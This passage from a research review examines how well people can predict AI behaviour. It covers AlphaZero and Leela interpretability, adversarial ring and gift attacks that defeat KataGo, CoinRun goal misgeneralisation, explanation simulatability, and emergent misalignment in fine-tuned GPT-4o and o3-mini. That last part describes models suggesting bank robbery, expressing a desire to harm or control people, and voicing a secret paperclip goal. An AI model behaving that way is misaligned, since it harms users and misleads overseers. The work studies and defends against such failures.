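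Each part of this plan is familiar to chess players, who know about provoking weaknesses and occasionally sacrifice queens. Schut and colleagues say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas. The grandmaster who studied the concept called a plan from another of its puzzles "not natural", but could explain what several of the moves achieved.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them which concept a puzzle illustrated or explain anything in words. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

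| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's answers and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so one player's results cannot confirm that a concept studied by another is learnable.

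Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times as in the published figures. The gain is still probably not just chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. Schut and colleagues describe the study as only a proof of concept because the sample is so small.

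We also can't tell exactly what the grandmasters learned. The researchers assigned puzzles at random to the first and last phases, but with only four per concept, one phase could easily have had harder puzzles. Practice may also have helped. After seeing a dozen positions in which the obvious attack was wrong, a strong player might start looking for quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think experienced grandmasters are less prone to it because they already look for such moves routinely.

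The published study describes no control group, though one would have helped. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this kind of comparison only with the student networks, which learned more from examples of the concept than from random positions.

The study gives reasonable evidence that people can learn some ideas that machines discover. But even after studying AlphaZero's answers, four of the best players in the world failed to find its move in 27 of 51 puzzles. The researchers had chosen difficult positions, so the players would presumably do better in ordinary ones.

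### Looking ahead inside Leela

A network could use familiar concepts but combine them in an unfamiliar way. People choose chess moves partly by imagining the moves that might follow. Leela Chess Zero normally looks ahead with a search program that uses its network to explore continuations, but the network can also choose a move without the search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence that the network considers future moves internally.

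*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) describes how researchers took a chess puzzle with one winning move and changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the move no longer won. They ran both boards through the network, copied the activity for a single square from the altered board into the run on the original, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. A large fall means that the original activity on that square had been helping the network choose the move.

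Jenner and colleagues found that the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The third move is the player's own next move after the opponent replies. An attention head carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and when they cut that link, the correct move often became much less likely. They could also use a probe to read the third move from the network's activity.

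Cruz extended this to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth from the starting position. The probe could still read the seventh move, but with low accuracy, only slightly better than from an untrained network. "Seven moves ahead" therefore describes a faint trace of the player's fourth move, not a clear plan that far into the future.

Cruz also examined positions in which Leela gave two moves about equal probability. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line of play, the first move of the other line often became more likely. This suggests that the network weighs alternatives, as a human player does. The pattern varied a lot between types of position, and which attention heads were important depended on whether the line ended in checkmate.

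Cruz says he can't tell from his results whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Either could make information about future moves affect the current one. The distinction matters for prediction because a general planning method should work in unfamiliar positions, while stored patterns may fail there. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike its training data or under slightly different rules.

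Networks can learn to plan without an opponent. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), this work shows that the planning affects what the networks do. Sokoban rewards thinking ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Networks may therefore learn to plan because many tasks demand it, whether or not they face an opponent.

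### Winning moves that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela's network plays the moves it finds by looking ahead. Their main tool was the logit lens, which shows what a network would choose if it stopped partway through its computation. They switched off all layers after a chosen one and checked which move the network chose. Playing strength rose steadily with depth, from a rating of just under 1,000 after six layers to 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 after all 15.

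In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". From puzzles chosen because they seem to require looking ahead, the researchers collected 23,601 that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles had a winning line that ended in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead was still working. In 61.6% of these puzzles, cutting the single link from the third move's square to the first move's square affected the winning move more than cutting the attention head's other 4,095 links together. In one puzzle, cutting that link reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

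The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The later layers also increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test this, they used ordinary positions to find a direction in the network's activity associated with reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activity the opposite way, one layer before the end. The network then solved 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%, and 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Pushing the activity in random directions helped much less.

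This is good evidence that a preference for safety suppresses some winning moves, but the steering did more than restore moves the network had already found. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making a network more aggressive should improve its puzzle score anyway, because puzzles reward sacrifices more than ordinary games do. The steered network solved a higher share of the forgotten puzzles in that set, 62.4%, which fits the researchers' explanation. The steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

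Leela's network learns to match the results of a search through possible moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the reward doesn't seem to have caused the failures. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a habit that usually works to cases where it doesn't. With enough search, the full engine still finds the winning moves.

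Understanding a method inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. Someone who discovered Leela's look-ahead and expected it to determine the move would be wrong in thousands of these puzzles. But the preference for safety that interferes is a familiar one, since many human players also overlook a winning sacrifice because a safer move looks good. Sandmann and colleagues ran the steering and patching tests on only one network, and they haven't worked out how it implements this preference.

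### The same network at different strengths

Researchers can also find different things inside the same network depending on the conditions in which they examine it. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), Litman studied Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players of different abilities. A user can set the rating it imitates without changing its weights.

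Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured the effect on a chosen move. He then calculated how deep in the network the important heads were on average:

average depth = sum of (layer number × effect in that layer) / total effect

For example, if the heads in layer 2 have a combined effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have an effect of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

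Average depth increased with the rating for every type of move he measured. It increased most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, moving 0.88 of a layer deeper in an eight-layer network. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as important and accounted for 30% of the total effect at the highest rating. So a researcher who studied forks only at the lowest rating could miss much of the mechanism the network uses at the highest.

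Maia-3 learned from human games, so this result is weak evidence about whether self-play makes networks strange. Most of the experiments also used only one size of network. The result is more useful as a warning that a developer who inspects a system under one set of conditions may miss the parts that matter under another.

### What the searches leave out

Probes are biased towards finding human concepts because people choose what to look for. McGrath and colleagues mostly tested AlphaZero for concepts that chess programmers had written down, using positions from human games. They could discover that the network represented king safety, but they had no probe for a concept without a name, and they didn't test positions that human players never reach. Schut and colleagues didn't rely on a fixed list, but they looked only for concepts that a weighted sum of the network's activations can pick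 out, and kept only those that another network could learn.

Much of these networks remains unexplained. McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activity into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance. They recognised some of the patterns but left most of those in the later layers unexplained. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's terms to measure Leela's preference for safety, but acknowledged that the network probably has features that don't fit neatly into those terms.

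Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar change with depth in another grandmaster-level network. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be right, but low accuracy doesn't prove it, because a network eventually has to choose a move and may discard information about the centre once it has used it. McGrath and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaZero's later layers either select moves or compute something outside the researchers' list of concepts.

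These results suggest that human and machine chess partly converge. Self-play led AlphaZero to many concepts that people already had, and people seem able to learn some of the unfamiliar ones. But researchers can't yet describe most of what its later layers do. The results also provide very little evidence about whether competition produces strange goals, because everyone already knew that AlphaZero and Leela were trained to win at chess.

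Nobody seems to have measured how much of such a network's play the known concepts explain. Researchers could try by building a second program to predict the network's moves in new positions from the values of those concepts alone. Its errors would give a rough upper limit on how much the concepts leave unexplained, since some errors would come from the second program's own weaknesses.

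## Tests of how well people can predict AI behaviour

Few researchers have directly tested forecasts of AI behaviour, and fewer have tested them on systems that learned by competing. The best-studied competitive case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned through self-play. Other tests involve agents trained by reinforcement learning without a learning opponent, a chess program that imitates people, and language models. The results of these other tests apply less directly to self-play.

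### Beating KataGo with bad play

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and much better than any professional. Most people would have been confident that it would beat an opponent that loses to amateurs.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas a program trained by self-play learns from both sides' moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, rather than assuming, as in self-play, that its opponent would choose as it does. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Because the attacker started from random play, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that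 searched more before each move.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass while some of the attacker's stones were still inside KataGo's territory, then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, that territory didn't count. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

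Repeating the training against the patched program produced a very different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo without the patch still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

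The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it modelled Wang as if he were KataGo, but the researchers expect it would have lost anyway.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. An observer who reasoned from KataGo's goal and general competence would have predicted the wrong winner in almost every game against the attacker. The observer would have been right that KataGo was playing to win, but wrong to assume that a program that plays so well in ordinary games plays well in every game.

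### Rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. Against the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. That estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring, so anyone using it to predict the result would have had almost no warning.

In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says he suspects that the network judges a group's safety by a simple rule that passes information about liberties from stone to stone. The rule can count liberties correctly in a chain with two ends, but in a ring it could count the same liberties more than once. Wu estimated that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so self-play would provide few examples to correct it. He was more than 70% confident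 that this explanation was broadly right.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was fairly similar in the 25th layer but very different in a few parts of the 26th. Adversarial training changed the same parts. This suggests that the misjudgement arises there, though it doesn't confirm Wu's account of the rule.

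People could understand the weakness once they had seen it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

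He also used the method to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The attacking program, which chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs. So people can use a known weakness in one system to predict weaknesses in others, at least when the systems learned in similar ways.

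But nobody seems to have predicted this weakness, even though an amateur can understand it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for training and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited the weakness. A program trained specifically to search for weaknesses found it.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already begun using the first, which starts a small share of self-play games from positions with rings on the board. In the second, an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo trained against what it found, over nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness.

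Each defended program did well against attacks it had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers against it:

| Defence | New attack | Positions visited per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
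| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender visited 4,096 positions per move. FAR.AI, a research institute that employed several of the researchers, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 positions. Defending against one fixed attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. Wang and colleagues think that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical.

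Even so, training on many examples of rings didn't give the networks a general understanding of them. The attackers varied the rings' sizes and the shapes inside them. To a person, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop, but a network could learn to handle one version and still lose to the next. The transformer's failure suggests that the original network design isn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never have to correct an error that both sides make.

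By 2024, someone who had followed this research could have usefully forecast that a newly trained attacker would probably beat the latest version of KataGo, probably by using a ring. The forecast would have missed the gift attack. In that attack, KataGo lets its opponent take two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves it forbids.

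The KataGo project's update log lists strong new networks released since these tests, in March and April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that provides Go analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has a major new design based on transformers, and claims that it makes fewer errors in complicated fights. There seem to be no published tests of the ring attack against the 2026 networks. The change to transformers is not much reassurance by itself, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness.

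In July 2026, the Go program KataGo lost a match that experts had expected it to win. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success for Shin, and that some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), Shin had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. If he meant 10% per game, his estimate implied a chance of under 3% of winning at least two of the three games.

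Three games are too few to show that these forecasts were unreasonable, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap. The reports describe calm territorial play in the deciding game and don't mention a ring. Shin had spent months studying the program and noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. He could therefore predict something about its style of play, which is useful for an opponent who starts with a lead.

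### The coin at the end of the level

KataGo's failures were failures of skill, but a system can also keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal, as the driving system did when it headed for the railway station. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of failure in simple video games.

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

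Watching the agents during training would not have been enough to predict this. An agent that has learned to reach the coin, one that has learned to go right and one that has learned to reach the wall all behave the same way when the coin is beside the wall on the right. But an observer could have listed these possibilities by asking what else was always true when an agent succeeded. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, or that offer more frequent signs of progress. This would have made "go right" a sensible guess, though not a certain one.

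After seeing an agent run past the coin, the researchers still couldn't tell whether it was heading right or heading for the wall, so they made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

A researcher who had looked inside the system might have predicted the opposite, that the agent would stop at the wall. The agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The prediction would follow from taking the critic's values to be the agent's goal. In fact, the actor and the critic had each learned a different substitute for the intended goal.

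To separate a wrong goal from simple incompetence, Langosco and colleagues consider the path τ that a system takes in new conditions. They calculate how probable that path would be if the system were pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and how probable it would be if the system were following a fixed set of responses without one. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

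*p*_agent(τ) > *p*_device(τ)

where "device" means the system without a goal. In a small grid maze, they gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location. A path that repeated memorised moves and got stuck received only 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments, and it says nothing about whether the network represents its goal internally. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that their agents contain a learned objective of the kind Hubinger describes.

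The other games also produced goals that are easy to describe. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, even though it had no use for half of them.

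These goals are wrong but not very strange, since a person who had learned the games from the same examples might also have been unsure whether to follow colour or shape. Agents trained from different random starting settings also behaved consistently, so anyone who had tested one could have predicted what the next would do. None of the agents faced an opponent that was learning, so the experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce unintended goals without competition, but not whether competition would make those goals stranger.

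### More varied training

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more random levels increased this effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the coin's position varied only within the last 20% of the level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

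The maze task required more variety in training. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent did better, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. So the amount of variety needed depends on the task, and there is no obvious way to know it in advance. Developers also have to choose the right thing to vary. CoinRun already generated levels with many different layouts, which taught the agents to handle obstacles but not to seek the coin.

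Another approach is to let the system keep learning after conditions change. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained with a method called ACE, that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving reward information there. The paper reports that the agent pursued the coin. This is encouraging, but the agent had an advantage over those in the original experiment, which never saw the new levels during training.

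### Predicting a move from the way a person plays

Chess allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can count how often a program and a person choose the same move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Stockfish chose the human move 33 to 41% of the time, and that an open-source version of AlphaZero didn't predict human moves well either. They then built a program called Maia by training a version of AlphaZero's design on human games to predict what a person would play.

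*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia matches human moves over 50% of the time, more often than other engines. Maia can also imitate players of a particular strength. Since it uses a version of AlphaZero's design, the difference can't come mainly from the type of network. The training data seems to matter more, though Maia also chooses its moves without searching ahead, which may explain some of the difference.

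Even a program built to predict people's moves is wrong in a large share of positions. Some of the errors are probably unavoidable, because players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position, and so does one player on different days. Later programs have improved on the original. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model that accounts for both players' skill and predicts human moves better across most levels of move quality. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia.

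*Modeling the Centaur* also tested whether Maia shares some known human biases, and most of them seemed to appear in its moves. Human players are thought to overlook backward moves, but Maia played them no less often than Leela did. A program can match people's choices fairly often without making all their characteristic mistakes.

Tests of whether people can predict a self-play program are much rarer than studies like these, which test whether machines can predict people. The closest to such a test is probably the grandmaster study, in which the players still missed AlphaZero's move in just over half of the final puzzles.

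### Guessing what a language model can do

People who use language models usually need to predict whether an answer will be right, and seldom its exact words. To study how people make this prediction, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. In each example, a person saw whether a model had answered one question correctly, then revised their belief about whether it would answer another correctly.

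People generalise in consistent ways that a language-processing model could predict. Someone who sees a person solve a hard physics problem will reasonably expect that person to manage simple arithmetic. The same inference about a language model may fail, because its abilities may not be correlated in the way a person's are.

Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes are heavily penalised, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, so a model is worth using only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. People distrust the weaker model and give it only 20 questions. It gets 19 right and 1 wrong, and scores 19 − 9 = 10. They trust the stronger model with 80 questions. It gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and scores 70 − 90 = −20. The stronger model scores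 lower despite giving more correct answers, because people misjudged which questions it would get wrong.

People's misjudgements of these models have little to do with strategic training, since the models learned mainly from human text. The familiar language may be part of the problem, because it encourages people to reason about a model as they would about a person. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and users have since had time to learn where models tend to fail. But models keep changing, so some of what users learn goes out of date.

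### Whether explanations help

A language model can also explain its answer, and one way to test the explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

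For example, a model might judge that a patient probably has heart disease and give chest pain during exercise as the deciding factor. If that explanation is true, an observer should be able to predict that the judgement may change for a similar patient without the pain. If the model had relied on age instead, the explanation would lead the observer to the wrong prediction.

The benefit of an explanation is then

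accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this measure to human and AI judges. The result can be close to zero because the explanation is poor or because the judges already predicted well without it. A negative result means the explanation misled them.

Recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations of its own answers helped a separate model predict its behaviour. The explanations also contained information that an outside observer didn't have. This suggests that models have some access to the reasons for their own behaviour.

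*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. The researchers gave five predictor models, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, a transcript of another model's behaviour, with or without that model's explanation. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models, one about fifty times larger than the other, didn't improve the predictions. The researchers then trained these models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong about what would change the behaviour. The paper suggests that its result may differ from the earlier one because the studies tested different kinds of task.

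The accuracy of predictions also depends on the type of explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes work by Hong and Roth in which models' written reasoning helped predictors much more than statements about which parts of the input were important.

The same paper argues that AI predictors can ignore the explanation. A predictor that has learned from similar text might answer the changed question itself and assume that the other model would give the same answer. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the explanation, and weaker evidence about whether a person could use it. Many of the newer tests use AI predictors because human studies are slow and expensive, so their results are only indirect evidence about people.

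All of these tests concern language models and explanations in ordinary language. KataGo doesn't explain its moves, but it estimates its chance of winning, and in the ring positions that estimate was confidently wrong. A system's explanations and estimates may be least useful in cases its training didn't cover, which is where people most need them.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a system does something unexpected, it may be steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or it may just be erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these possibilities by asking how much of a system's error repeats. It uses a standard formula from statistics:

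error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a system that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a system whose mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A system that always answers 3 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9. A system that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half averages 0, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its error is also 9. A system that alternates between 1 and 5 averages 3, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 4 and its total error is 13. Its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%.

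According to the paper, failures that are mostly bias will look like a system consistently pursuing the wrong objective, while failures that are mostly variance will look more like industrial accidents. The paper is named after a theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe in terms of a single goal. In one artificial environment, variance became the larger part of the error as models got larger. If that held more generally, there would be somewhat less reason to fear that advanced AI will steadily pursue a strange goal and more reason to fear unpredictable accidents. But a result from an artificial environment can't establish that the same is true of systems trained against opponents.

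The CoinRun agents' failure was clearly bias, since they ran past the coin in repeated training runs. KataGo's failure with rings also looks like bias, because the same attack worked in almost every game. Both failures surprised people but became easy to predict once someone had found them. If an error were mostly variance, more testing would show how often the system fails but not when it will fail.

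An error can also be consistent in each situation and still look erratic across situations. The KataGo networks that trained against ring attacks could handle one shape and fail on another that people found almost identical. Testing one position repeatedly would have shown consistent play, but little about how the program would handle another shape.

How much variance researchers find also depends on whether they measure actions or results. A poker program that bluffs at random would vary in its single bets, but its winnings over thousands of hands could still be steady.

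## The argument that language models stay human-like

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but language models are first trained on a huge amount of mostly human-written text. Some researchers think this keeps the models recognisably human-like, even if later training rewards them for strategy.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this argument at length in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they could study versions of Claude that outsiders can't examine. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people can understand its products. The three researchers don't claim that the central idea is new. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described it in 2022, as did Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

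### One character among many

Predicting a story often means predicting the people in it. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. David writes a lukewarm reference. A model that continues this story sensibly has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

According to the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs from science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On this view, people can try to predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

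Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a way of updating on evidence. If developers reward the answer *y* to the message *x*, characters who would have given that answer become more likely. In symbols, this is Bayes's rule:

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) is proportional to *P*(*c*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where *c* is a possible character for the Assistant. Suppose the network starts out treating a well-meaning Assistant as 99 times as likely as a malicious one. Developers then train it on code with a security hole that nobody asked for, which a malicious programmer would write ten times as often as a well-meaning one. After one example, the odds in favour of good intentions fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. After two they are about even, and after three they are about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. Real training is much less tidy, but this shows how a few narrow examples could change a whole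 character.

If the argument is right, new behaviours that appear together should make sense for a single character. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from "unpredictable alien drives". They also expect the network to represent the Assistant with the same internal patterns it uses for characters in stories. For example, researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about a character facing one. Marks and colleagues are less sure whether the argument implies that a model's written reasoning will stay readable.

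The argument predicts behaviour that is familiar from human writing. This could include behaviour that no person would engage in, because some characters in human writing are not human, so "human-like" is slightly too strong a description. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. A commenter on a forum copy of *The persona selection model* pointed out that an AI obsessed with paperclips is itself a character that a network could learn to simulate.

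### What training on insecure code did

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) The resulting model sometimes expressed a desire to harm or control people in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called "emergent misalignment".

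Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that attacked KataGo, reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice didn't have this effect.

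Someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice about cars is more likely than most people to give criminal advice about money. According to the persona selection model, a language model trained on bad car advice also suggested robbing banks because the training made a malicious or mocking Assistant more likely, and that character then answered questions about other subjects too.

If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns to produce the same code but doesn't become broadly hostile. A helpful programmer who has been asked for insecure code is about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so by Bayes's rule the code barely changes the odds that the programmer is malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The result is some of the best evidence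 for their argument, because the code is the same with or without the request and only what it implies about the programmer changes.

Betley and colleagues found the same kind of generalisation with harmless training data. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states.

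### Features for bad characters

If fine-tuning selects a character that the network could already simulate, researchers should be able to find traces of that character from pre-training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the tool on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

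From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Marks and colleagues note that in pre-training documents this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters.

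The misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code was also easy to undo, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it fully. This would be surprising if the fine-tuning had created new goals, but less so if it had changed which existing character the model simulated.

Wang and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to the training that produces surprising game players. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving bad advice. A reward is a single number, so the model had no examples of malicious answers to imitate. It still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy". The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, which suggests that the model's character before this training matters.

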